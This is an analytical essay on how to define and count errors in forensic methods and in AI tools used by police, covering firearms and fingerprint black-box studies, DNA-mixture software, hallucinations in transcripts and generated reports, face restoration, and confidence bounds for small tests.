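PCAST excluded inconclusive results when calculating error rates, because evidence against a defendant is usually a definite conclusion. It described a method that, in 1,000 tests, produced 990 inconclusive results, ten false matches and no correct answers. Reporting an error rate of 1 percent would be misleading, because every definite answer was wrong.

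Ulery and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if it contradicted the truth, because researchers know whether two prints came from the same finger but have no comparable way of knowing whether a smudged print contains enough detail to decide. For some pairs, "inconclusive" may be the best possible answer.

An examiner could avoid every error by calling all the hard comparisons inconclusive. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, point out that almost all such studies count these answers as correct. In a palm-print study they examined, when one examiner chose "inconclusive", another reached a definite decision on the same pair 61 percent of the time. Many of the inconclusive answers therefore reflected the examiner's caution or skill as well as the quality of the print.

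Counting every inconclusive answer as an error overstates the error rate. An examiner who declines to decide has not accused anyone, but a jury told of a 35 percent "error rate" could conclude that examiners falsely link a third of innocent people's guns to crimes. Counting inconclusive answers as errors would also reward guessing, as many tests of language models already do. The best solution is to publish all the counts and state what each rate measures. A police force can use the 1.0 percent rate to estimate how many false identifications to expect from a batch of different-source comparisons, provided that its cases resemble the test. It also needs to know that a third of those comparisons may produce no decision.

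### A second large firearms study

PCAST found that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because there was only one suitable study. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) supplied another large one in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. They work for the FBI Laboratory but excluded examiners connected with the bureau. Their 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition to make the comparisons difficult.

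The new study produced even more inconclusive answers than the first. The table gives the false positive rates for all different-source comparisons under each way of counting.

| Study and evidence | False identifications | Inconclusive | Total comparisons | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives dropped | Inconclusives wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, fingerprints | 6 | 455 | 4,083 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.3% |
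| 2014, cartridge cases | 22 | 735 | 2,178 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| 2022, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 2,842 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| 2022, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 2,835 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |

Examiners called 65 percent of the different-gun bullet comparisons inconclusive, but only 20 percent of the same-gun ones. This is partly because every comparison involved guns of the same make and model, so examiners could not rule a gun out by obvious differences in design. In addition, 7 percent of the examiners worked under laboratory policies that let them decline to rule out a gun when the only basis for doing so was its individual marks.

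Examiners could choose from three kinds of "inconclusive". Level A meant some agreement in the individual marks, but not enough for an identification. Level C meant some disagreement, but not enough for an elimination, and level B fell between the two. For bullets, level A was about equally common whether the guns were the same (9.0 percent) or different (9.4 percent). Level C was ten times as common when the guns were different (26.2 percent against 2.6 percent). A level C answer is therefore evidence in a suspect's favour, and it would be wrong to score it as a false positive. A laboratory that reports only "inconclusive" leaves that evidence out.

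The average rate also describes few individual examiners. With bullets, 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors of either kind, while the worst performer wrongly reported a match in 4 of 18 comparisons of bullets from different guns. Similarly, in the first Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. A court therefore needs the individual examiner's results as well as the average for the profession.

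The chance that a reported match is wrong depends on the proportion of true matches among the comparisons, so even an accurate false positive rate doesn't measure it. In the 2022 bullet comparisons, examiners made 1,076 correct identifications and 20 false ones, so 1.8 percent of the identifications were wrong. About a third of the comparisons involved bullets from the same gun. If only one in ten had, and the examiners had performed equally well on each kind, about 7.6 percent of their identifications would have been wrong. Ulery and colleagues make the same point about fingerprints. Detectives who compare a print with those of a few strong suspects will usually encounter a higher proportion of true matches than detectives who search a huge database.

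### Volunteers and missing answers

Examiners who volunteer for a demanding test may be more confident or more skilled than those who don't. For the 2022 firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest but 173 took part. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over this self-selection.

Participants may also skip some comparisons. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 different-source comparisons and receive 600 answers, including three false identifications. The reported error rate is 0.5 percent. If participants skipped the hardest comparisons and would have got 5 percent of them wrong, answering all 1,000 would have added 20 errors and raised the rate to 2.3 percent. If they skipped at random, the missing answers would have made little difference to the rate.

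Khan and Carriquiry applied statistical models of missing answers to the palm-print study. In the data for its false positive rate, 44 percent of the examiners who agreed to take part had answered nothing, and the rest had left 37 percent of their assigned items unanswered. Khan and Carriquiry calculated that an error rate reported as 0.4 percent could be at least 8.4 percent, even with inconclusive answers counted as correct. If inconclusive answers were also treated as missing, the rate could exceed 28 percent.

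Those higher figures are estimates that depend on assumptions about missing answers. Khan and Carriquiry present their models as a starting point and say that better adjustments would require researchers to release more data about the examiners and the samples. Still, the calculation shows that a very low published error rate can depend heavily on how missing answers are treated. This is less of a concern for the 2025 fingerprint study, which received about 91 percent of its assigned responses.

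Monson and colleagues argue that their rates may be an upper limit for real casework, because their samples were unusually hard. They also told participants not to use their laboratories' normal checks, which might catch some errors. But examiners who know they are being tested may be more cautious than usual, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) notes that little is known about the thresholds examiners use in real cases. PCAST added that casework can expose examiners to biasing information, such as a suspect's confession. Nobody yet knows which of these influences is strongest.

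Forensic examiners can decline to take part in a study, but a tester can run a generative model on every item. Answers can still be missing if the model refuses a request or the software fails. If the tester drops those items, a transcription tool that fails on the noisiest calls will seem more accurate than it is.

### The Justice Department's objections

Several courts cited PCAST's report when they limited testimony about firearms. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice responded with a statement that rejected much of the report's reasoning.

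The department accepted that none of PCAST's criteria was controversial individually, but denied that a study had to meet all of them to count. PCAST had compared its approach to the testing of drugs and medical devices, and the department pointed out that the official guidance on such testing is explicitly non-binding. The international standard for testing laboratories also lets each laboratory choose a suitable design. The department preferred to judge the research as a whole, because studies with different weaknesses can support each other.

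Combining studies helps only if their weaknesses differ. Ten closed-set studies share the same flaw, which is that the right gun is always present, and combining them doesn't remove it. The department defended the design by arguing that many of these studies used guns made one after another, which leave very similar marks, and that real evidence often arrives in groups. But the right gun is still always present, however difficult the samples are. Stroman, one of the closed-set researchers, acknowledged that leaving out some of the guns would better reflect real casework.

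The department's other main objection was that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. Rates vary with the difficulty of the samples, the skill of the participants and the rules of the test, and black-box studies leave out safeguards such as review by a second examiner. Some critics of the studies partly agree. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) disputes that a study with PCAST's recommended features can establish an error rate for a whole discipline.

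This is a good argument against quoting one error rate for all fingerprints, but PCAST had not done that. It gave two very different bounds, 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, and asked for separate rates for prints of different quality. If rates vary with conditions, researchers need to test more conditions. The department also relied on combined results when they were favourable. After arguing that error rates cannot be generalised from one setting to another, it cited about 20 firearms studies to suggest that examiners are "very accurate".

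The department's summary of those studies gives a range of false positive rates from zero to just over 1 percent, but its table includes 1.2 and 1.7 percent. Several entries in the table, including those two, are not false positive rates. According to the department's notes, the 1.2 percent appears to be the share of true matches that examiners failed to identify, and the 1.7 percent is the share of identifications that were wrong. That share is usually lower than the false positive rate when most of the questioned items in a test have a true match. For the Miami-Dade firearms study, the department divided 11 false identifications by 2,745 identifications and got 0.4 percent. PCAST had used only the bullets whose gun was missing from the test, and found that about 2 percent of the definite answers were wrong.

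The department also argued that the risk of error in the particular case matters more than a general error rate, and that an innocent defendant's best protection is to have the evidence retested. Retesting is valuable, which is one reason to keep the original recording when a model transcribes it. But a second examiner using an unreliable method can repeat the first one's mistake, and defendants need some idea of the error rate to know whether a retest is worth seeking.

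Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the department to retract its statement. It objected that the statement was unsigned, dwelt on terminology and offered no scientific alternative to PCAST's approach. The department had spent several pages disputing whether visual comparison is a form of measurement, but did not answer PCAST's conclusion that bite-mark analysis was unlikely ever to become valid. The complaint about alternatives is somewhat unfair because the department proposed weighing many kinds of study together, though it did not say what results would lead it to reject a method.

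### Limited approval for DNA-mixture software

PCAST's treatment of DNA mixtures answers the department's best objection, because it ties approval to particular conditions. When several people have touched an object, their DNA overlaps in the sample. A small peak in the results may be a real genetic feature of someone who left very little DNA or an artefact of the test. Analysts used to rely heavily on their own judgment to interpret such mixtures. In 2015, Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate the statistics in some old cases after the rules had changed. In one case, the chance that a random person's DNA would fit the mixture rose from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

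Computer programs now apply fixed mathematical rules to DNA mixtures. This makes the analysis more consistent, but the rules vary between programs, so the results can differ. In a New York murder case, the two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results on whether the defendant's DNA could be in a sample from under the victim's fingernail, and the judge excluded the evidence.

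PCAST limited its support for the programs to mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA, because published tests had adequately covered only that range. The sample also had to contain enough DNA for the program. For two-person mixtures, PCAST suggested that a share of about 10 percent could be enough. There was little evidence beyond those limits. Two published studies of TrueAllele had tested only 7 and 17 known four-person mixtures, and two of STRmix had tested 2 and 3. Medical laboratories typically use hundreds of samples to validate an important diagnostic test, and PCAST estimated that preparing that many DNA mixtures would take a few weeks at most.

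The programs' developers had also run most of the studies. PCAST asked independent groups to find out where accuracy declined as they varied the number of people, their shares of the DNA and whether they were related. It expected the approved range to grow as these groups published more results.

A police force could likewise approve a transcription tool for two speakers in a quiet room but not for muffled telephone calls. Such limits only help if users can tell whether a new case falls inside them. This can be difficult with DNA because the number of people in a mixture is often uncertain. An analyst who mistakes four contributors for three will unknowingly use the program outside its tested range. Some limits for recordings and photographs are easier to enforce because software can estimate the background noise or count the pixels across a face before a model processes the file.

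## How to define and count errors in generated text and images

Before a police force approves a transcription tool for only some recordings, much as PCAST approved DNA software for only some uses, it has to decide what counts as an error. A two-page case summary can state the date correctly, describe the wrong car and omit the alibi.

### NIST's guidance on validation

*Validation in Forensic Science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's general guidance for forensic laboratories, which divides validation into three elements. The laboratory defines the method's scope (its purpose and conditions of use) and the requirements the method must meet. It measures how well the method performs within that scope. Then it decides whether the performance is acceptable. The guidance gives no pass mark because requirements differ between laboratories and uses.

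For a transcription tool, the scope might be emergency calls in English with a single caller, where the transcripts are used only as investigative leads and not as evidence in court. The requirement might be a limit on how often the tool invents a name or address.

An administrator first authorises the method for a range of uses, and an analyst then decides whether it suits the evidence in each case. Swofford and colleagues warn that calling an authorised method "validated" can lead people to skip the analyst's decision. A supervisor could authorise a tool for telephone calls, but the investigator with the muffled call would still have to check whether anyone had tested it on calls that muffled.

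The guidance also has five principles for collecting and using test data. One is that validation never ends, because both methods and evidence change. Swofford and colleagues mention methods that rely on regularly updated software or web services, a group that includes most generative tools.

A laboratory should record the conditions of every test next to the output, because pooled results can mislead. Suppose a transcription tool invents words in 1 percent of 900 clear calls and 30 percent of 100 noisy ones. Its pooled rate is 3.9 percent, which is far too high for the clear calls and far too low for the noisy ones.

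The tests should also cover the full range of conditions in which people will use the method. Laboratories can share data to spread the work. They can sometimes estimate performance between two tested conditions, but estimates outside the tested range are often unsound. For example, tests with light and heavy traffic noise may support an estimate for moderate traffic noise, but they are a poor guide to performance on a call from a nightclub.

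A laboratory should measure everything relevant to how well the method works, and state the uncertainty in each figure. Error rates alone don't fully describe a method that can give more than two answers. If a face-matching program can return only "match" or "no match", two rates describe it completely: how often it returns "match" for pictures of the same person, and how often it does so for pictures of different people. Each extra answer, such as "unsure", adds two more rates. A generated report needs even more figures, because its claims can go wrong in several ways.

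Analysts should report each result with the method's performance, both in general and in conditions like those of the case. For example, the transcript of a muffled call would come with the tool's error rate on muffled calls.

### Splitting a text into claims

Testers can count the errors in free text by splitting it into its smallest checkable claims. Suppose a caller tells the police that he is near Mill Street, probably until Friday, that his brother has the car, and that nobody is hurt. A model's summary might contain four claims:

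| Claim in the summary | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The caller was near Mill Street. | Supported | He said so. |
| He would stay until Friday. | Overstated | He said "probably". |
| He was alone. | Unsupported | Nothing in the call settles it. |
| He had the car with him. | Contradicted | He said that his brother had it. |

The summary also leaves out that nobody is hurt. Testers have to count omissions separately, because an omission contains no claim to label. Before they read the model's summary, they should list the facts a good summary would contain, or they may overlook what the model left out.

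The error rate, meaning the share of claims that are wrong, depends on how much else the model writes. One false address among ten claims gives an error rate of 10 percent. If the model adds 40 obvious but true statements, the rate falls to 2 percent, but officers would still go to the wrong house. Testers should also publish the number of errors per document and the share of documents with at least one serious error.

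They also need to decide in advance which errors are serious. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported tests of seven AI platforms by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were inaccurate or outdated, but only 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Publishing both figures is better than combining them into a weighted score, which would require someone to decide how many misspelt names are as bad as one wrong address.

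Refusals also need a separate count. In the same research, 32 percent of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions asked in English. A tester who scored only the completed answers would miss that difference.

### The Android reporting study

In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored forensic reports claim by claim. In July 2026, they had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B write reports on the contents of two Android phones. None of these language models was among the strongest available at the time. They instructed the models to use only the supplied records, cite them, avoid unsupported interpretation and state any limitations.

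The first case used a public set of Android 13 data. The researchers gave the models 2,192 reviewed records and separately listed 27 facts that a report should contain. The second case used one researcher's old LG phone. Its package had 65 records, none of which justified a reportable finding under the study's rules.

Each model wrote one report per case, and the researchers split the six reports into 612 claims. They excluded 17 claims that had no factual content.

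| Case and model | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Gemini | 156 | 43 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Public data, Llama | 85 | 56 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Public data, Qwen | 175 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LG phone, Gemini | 4 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LG phone, Llama | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| LG phone, Qwen | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 424 | 163 | 4 | 4 | 17 |

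Twenty-eight percent of the 595 claims with factual content were unsupported or contradicted, a share that Das and colleagues call the hallucination rate. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since "unsupported" means only that the evidence did not establish them. Including such a claim in a forensic report is still an error, because a reader will assume that the phone's records back every statement.

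All three models included all 27 listed facts in their reports on the public data, so counting only omissions would have shown no errors. But Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, Qwen for 145 of 189, and Llama for none of 135. An invalid citation can give the wrong identifier for a real record or point to a record that isn't in the evidence, so an investigator has to check each one.

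The LG phone served as a blank control. In chemistry, a blank is a sample known to contain none of the target substance, so any reading must come from the method itself. The correct number of findings for the phone was zero, but the models produced 65 claims. Eight were supported and 17, all from Llama, were the excluded statements, so these 25 should not be counted as fabrications. Of the other 40, 38 were unsupported, one was contradicted and one was overstated.

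The blank package still contained technical records, which makes it more realistic, and the models often made unjustified claims based on them. Das and colleagues point out that a file or a timestamp does not by itself show who used a phone, or why. Seized phones are full of such records, so a model that reads intentions into them could incriminate someone even if it invents no files.

The blank also shows why testers should publish counts as well as rates. All three of Llama's factual claims about the LG phone were unsupported, a hallucination rate of 100 percent. Qwen's rate was lower, at 84 percent, but it made 21 unsupported or contradicted claims. Pooling the two cases makes the overall rate depend on how many blanks the test includes. The hallucination rate was 23 percent for the public data and 81 percent for the LG phone, so the combined rate of 28 percent would have been higher with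 more blanks.

Six reports are too few to establish how often any of these models makes errors in general. Das and colleagues ran each model only once per case, so they could not measure how much its reports varied between runs, and they do not rank the models. Hundreds of claims from only six documents provide less information than the same number from many documents. The LG phone was a deliberate stress test, not a typical investigation. The researchers also did not measure how long it took to check the claims, which may determine whether checking is practical for a police force.

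### A study of extracted evidence

A model that extracts items from a phone is easier to score than one that writes a report. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) used GPT-4 to find names, messages, searches and other items in a copy of a Samsung phone's data from a forensic training competition with published solutions. Of the 42 items GPT-4 returned, 40 were correct. The researchers then linked related items, such as a search and its time, and 68 of the 72 links were correct.

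Overall, 94 percent of links were correct, but only three of the five between an email address and an app were, compared with all 13 between an app and a Google search. In one of the two failures, the system tied an address to a Twitter account because the two appeared together, although no log connected them. Five links are too few for a reliable rate, but an investigator would most want to get the links between people and accounts right.

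Khatiwala and colleagues also report that the system found 100 percent of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this by assuming that it had missed nothing. To measure omissions, they would have had to compare its output with a full list of the evidence on the phone.

The researchers told GPT-4 to correct inconsistencies in the data, which adds the risk that it will change accurate values. In the worked example, the database has an email address beginning "heisenbergercarro" and the refined version begins "heisenbergcarro". The researchers may have dropped the "er" themselves when typing the example, but if GPT-4 removed it, it changed one person's address into what could be another's. A test should therefore compare every extracted value with the original, character by character.

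### Checking the people and models that assign labels

Two assessors can disagree about whether a claim goes beyond the evidence. In the Android study, three doctoral researchers, all authors, did the labelling, and the first and second assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims. The researchers resolved the other 118, recording each decision before they saw the competing labels. Those 118 claims are almost a fifth of the total, so how the researchers settled them could have changed the hallucination rate substantially.

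Raw agreement also flatters the assessors, because two people who mostly choose "supported" will often agree by luck. If both used the labels in the same proportions as the final dataset, they would have agreed on about 55.2 percent of the claims by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (0.807 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.57

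This rough estimate suggests only moderate agreement. Assessors can improve agreement by practising on examples and setting shared rules for borderline cases before the real test. People who did not design the study should also do some of the labelling.

Labelling by hand is slow, so many testers use another model as a grader. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes software in which a model compares each claim with the source it cites. The model checks whether the source supports the claim, whether the claim changes the source's level of certainty (such as "suggests" becoming "proves"), and whether it stretches a finding beyond its scope. These checks can show whether a claim matches its source, but not whether the source is right.

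A grader makes errors of its own, and they matter most when the tool under test is good. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones. If 5 percent of the claims are really unsupported, it will flag

(0.90 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.95) = 14 percent

of them, nearly three times the true rate. A tester who knows the grader's two error rates can work backwards to the 5 percent. That requires a sample of claims that people have labelled carefully, from the same kind of document, because a grader that does well on encyclopedia articles may do badly on phone records.

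Testers should not assume that a large language model is the best grader. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting hallucinations in transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on human-labelled recordings. The language models did worse than simple measures of the text, although those measures weakened without a correct transcript for comparison. The best single method examined Whisper's internal calculations and needed no correct transcript.

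### Error rates for transcription

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It weights all words equally, so confusing "did" with "didn't" counts the same as confusing "a" with "the". It also can't be calculated for a recording in which nobody speaks, because the number of words spoken is zero. Testers need blank controls, which are recordings without speech, to find out what a tool writes when there is nothing to transcribe.

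*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. The table compares OpenAI's large-v3 with a version other developers trained on Malay speech and on audio without speech.

| Audio without speech | Clips | Large-v3 wrote words | Large-v3 wrote anything | Malay version wrote words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 100% | 16.7% |
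| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% | 9.3% |

"Anything" includes a lone full stop, and police would not send officers to a house because of one, so the rate for words is more useful to them.

The Malay version recovered only 41.1 percent of the phrases that a voice had spoken, compared with 69.8 percent for large-v3, and it wrote nothing for 58 percent of the clips with repeated speech. Testing on blanks alone would miss these failures and make it look like the safer choice. Each blank test needs a matching test with real speech, because a tool that never wrote a word would score perfectly on blanks. Zolkepli trained new versions on both audio without speech and computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of them wrote words for only 2.4 percent of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken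 phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8 percent of a set of real recordings with no voices.

Hallucination rates are much lower when someone is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Koenecke and colleagues that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts contained unsupported content, and that roughly 38 percent of those included something harmful or misleading. The recordings came from a collection about aphasia, a language disorder, and the rate was higher for speakers who paused for longer, as a frightened caller might.

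The choice of test recordings can hide hallucinations. Zolkepli found them in 54.7 percent of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.41 percent of clips from GigaSpeech, which also includes YouTube audio. GigaSpeech's editors had cut its clips to the parts where people talk. A police force should test whole recordings, including the sirens and time on hold.

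Newer speech models also produce text when no one is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested its own system and four others, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on recordings of noise alone. The four others wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of the files, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5 percent.

### Testing restored images

For a face, which doesn't divide into claims, testers can measure whether restoration changes how people or software identify it. They take sharp photographs of known people or number plates, degrade them as a cheap camera would, and restore them with the tool. Then they try to identify the person or plate from the degraded version and from the restored one.

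Overall accuracy can rise even as the most dangerous errors, wrong identifications, become more common. Suppose none of 100 degraded face images produces an identification. After restoration, 30 produce a correct identification, 10 produce a wrong one and 60 still produce none. Accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points, but ten innocent people are now suspects. Testers should report the new wrong identifications separately. They should also include searches in which the right person isn't in the database, to avoid the flaw in the closed-set firearms studies.

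Testers can use number plates for a simple blank control. If they blur the characters until no information about them remains, the tool must have invented any plate number it then produces.

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, tested AI mask removal, an extreme kind of restoration. After a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online used the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a photograph, and the invented face led them to identify the agent as the publisher of a local newspaper. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini remove medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators, then used face-recognition software to compare the results with the senators' official portraits.

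The error rate depended on how strict the matching threshold was. At a threshold that wrongly matches one in 100 pairs of different people, 8.1 percent of the unmasked faces failed to match the right senator. At a threshold of one in a million, 52.3 percent failed. Pairs of real photographs of the same person almost never failed at either threshold. The output also varied between attempts. When ChatGPT unmasked the same senator 100 times, the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, on a scale where two real photographs of one person average 0.71.

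These figures count failures to match the right person. Cooper and Farid set the thresholds using pairs of real faces. They did not measure how often an invented face matches somebody else, the error that harmed the publisher. Senators may also be an easy test, because their faces probably appear often in the models' training data.

Studies of less drastic restoration disagree. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement raised recognition accuracy on degraded images by 55.4 percentage points. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that applying restoration tools to every image made recognition worse, sometimes catastrophically. Differences in the tools and the image damage could explain the conflict, so a laboratory has to test its own tool on images like those it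 handles.

Image-quality scores can't replace a count of errors. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that the restored images with the best quality scores are not the ones that face-recognition software identifies best.

### Testing the system that people will use

A model's error rate can change with the software that runs it. Whisper's original code has settings that help suppress doubtful text, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, leaves out four of them. Two suppliers could therefore sell the same version of Whisper with different error rates.

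Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit tested chatbots' answers about voting and found Claude wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the method. The testers had done part of the research through an API, which lets software send questions straight to a model, and Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through both the API and the web and found them comparable.

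Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because most voters use the website or the app. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of answer, but it was internal, so outsiders would need the questions and the counts to judge it. The interface to test also depends on the user. A police force whose supplier reaches the model through an API should test it through the API, since safeguards on a public website won't protect its officers.

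Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that two Claude models started a web search for 92 and 95 percent of test questions about the midterms. These rates are a useful check on one component, but they don't measure whether the answers were correct, since a model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline.

If an officer reviews every transcript before anyone acts on it, the officer is part of the system. Testers can give officers transcripts with known errors, under normal time pressure, and count how many errors remain after the review. If the tool invents an address in 5 percent of calls and officers catch 60 percent of those errors, 2 percent of the reviewed transcripts will still contain an invented address. Testers should also count the correct passages that officers change to wrong ones.

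### When to test again

Online tools can change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, while researchers were still collecting its answers about voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that in October ChatGPT gained a direct connection to voting information compiled with state and local officials. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions for questions about voting. Error rates measured before these changes may now be too high or too low.

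A police force should repeat its tests when any of the following changes:

- the model or its version, even if the product keeps its name
- the instructions, including any that the supplier adds out of sight
- settings such as reasoning effort, randomness or the maximum length of an answer
- the search tools, databases, filters or hosting software connected to the model
- the evidence, such as a new type of phone, a different language or noisier recordings
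- the review procedure, or the training and workload of the people who carry it out
- the use, for example when officers start to quote transcripts in warrant applications instead of treating them only as leads

A serious error in casework should also lead to new tests, because it may reveal a condition that the original ones missed.

The scale of the retest can depend on the change. A new model needs the full set of tests. After a small change to the instructions, a force could first run a fixed sample of ordinary cases, difficult ones and blanks, then repeat the full set if the results shift. Running the same sample every week would help catch changes that the supplier hasn't announced. The force should keep the sample private so that it doesn't enter a later model's training data.

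## How many tests are needed and how low the error rate must be

A supplier changes its transcription model, so a police force repeats its tests on 300 recorded calls and finds no invented addresses. The tool may still invent some. If it did so in one call out of 500, a test of 300 calls would find none more often than not. The force needs to know how high the error rate could be despite the clean result, and whether that rate is acceptable for what officers do with the transcripts.

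Swofford and colleagues set no general minimum for test data, because the amount needed depends on what the laboratory has to show. They add that a method that performs badly in a small test is unlikely to perform well in a larger one. A force therefore needs much less data to reject a bad tool than to approve a good one.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tool makes an error in a share p of cases, and the test cases are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance of n tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p rises. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

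(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n independent tests without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. The exact formula requires 299 clean tests for a bound of 1 percent and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1 percent.

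Surgeons have a similar problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the rule of three for groups of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples, the rule slightly overstates the upper bound on the complication rate. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. By the rule, up to 15 percent of pages could still contain a typo, while the exact calculation gives 14 percent. PCAST warned that even 25 comparisons without a false positive are compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 9.

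The 95 percent confidence level means that if the tool's true error rate were above the bound, a test result this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. That is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how good the tool seemed before the test.

When the test does find errors, the exact binomial method (also called Clopper-Pearson) extends the same idea. For k errors in n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is 5 percent:

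Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests went wrong. Software can solve the equation instantly. The table gives the number of tests a force needs for three limits.

| Errors found | Tests needed for a bound of 5% | Tests needed for a bound of 1% | Tests needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
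| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The force has to choose the number of tests before it starts. Suppose it plans to pass a tool that makes no errors in 299 tests, but when it finds one error, it extends the test to 473 and passes the tool if it finds no more. A tool with a true error rate of 1 percent would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

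PCAST accepted four methods of calculating the bound, which give results between 1.9 and 3.2 percent for no errors in 100 tests. The simplest textbook formula, the Wald interval, is not among the four. It gives a margin of error of zero whenever a test finds no errors, even if the test had only 20 cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated small tests of accurate systems and found that some of these 95 percent intervals contained the true value at most 60 percent of the time.

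Anglin also points out that only the relevant cases count towards the sample size. If one call in four mentions an address, a force needs about 1,200 calls to test the tool on 300 addresses.

### From claims to whole reports

An error rate of 1 percent per claim sounds low, but a case summary may contain 40 claims. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33 percent

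For no more than 5 percent of such reports to contain an error, at most about 0.13 percent of claims, or 1 in 780, could be wrong. Showing that would take more than 2,300 independent claims without an error. Testing whole reports is easier, since 59 reports without an error support the same 5 percent limit.

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same as the report gets longer, but it may not. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of correct facts gradually fell in longer responses. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier research in which hallucinations often became more common towards the end of an output. A force that measures the error rate in one-paragraph summaries should not apply it to ten-page reports.

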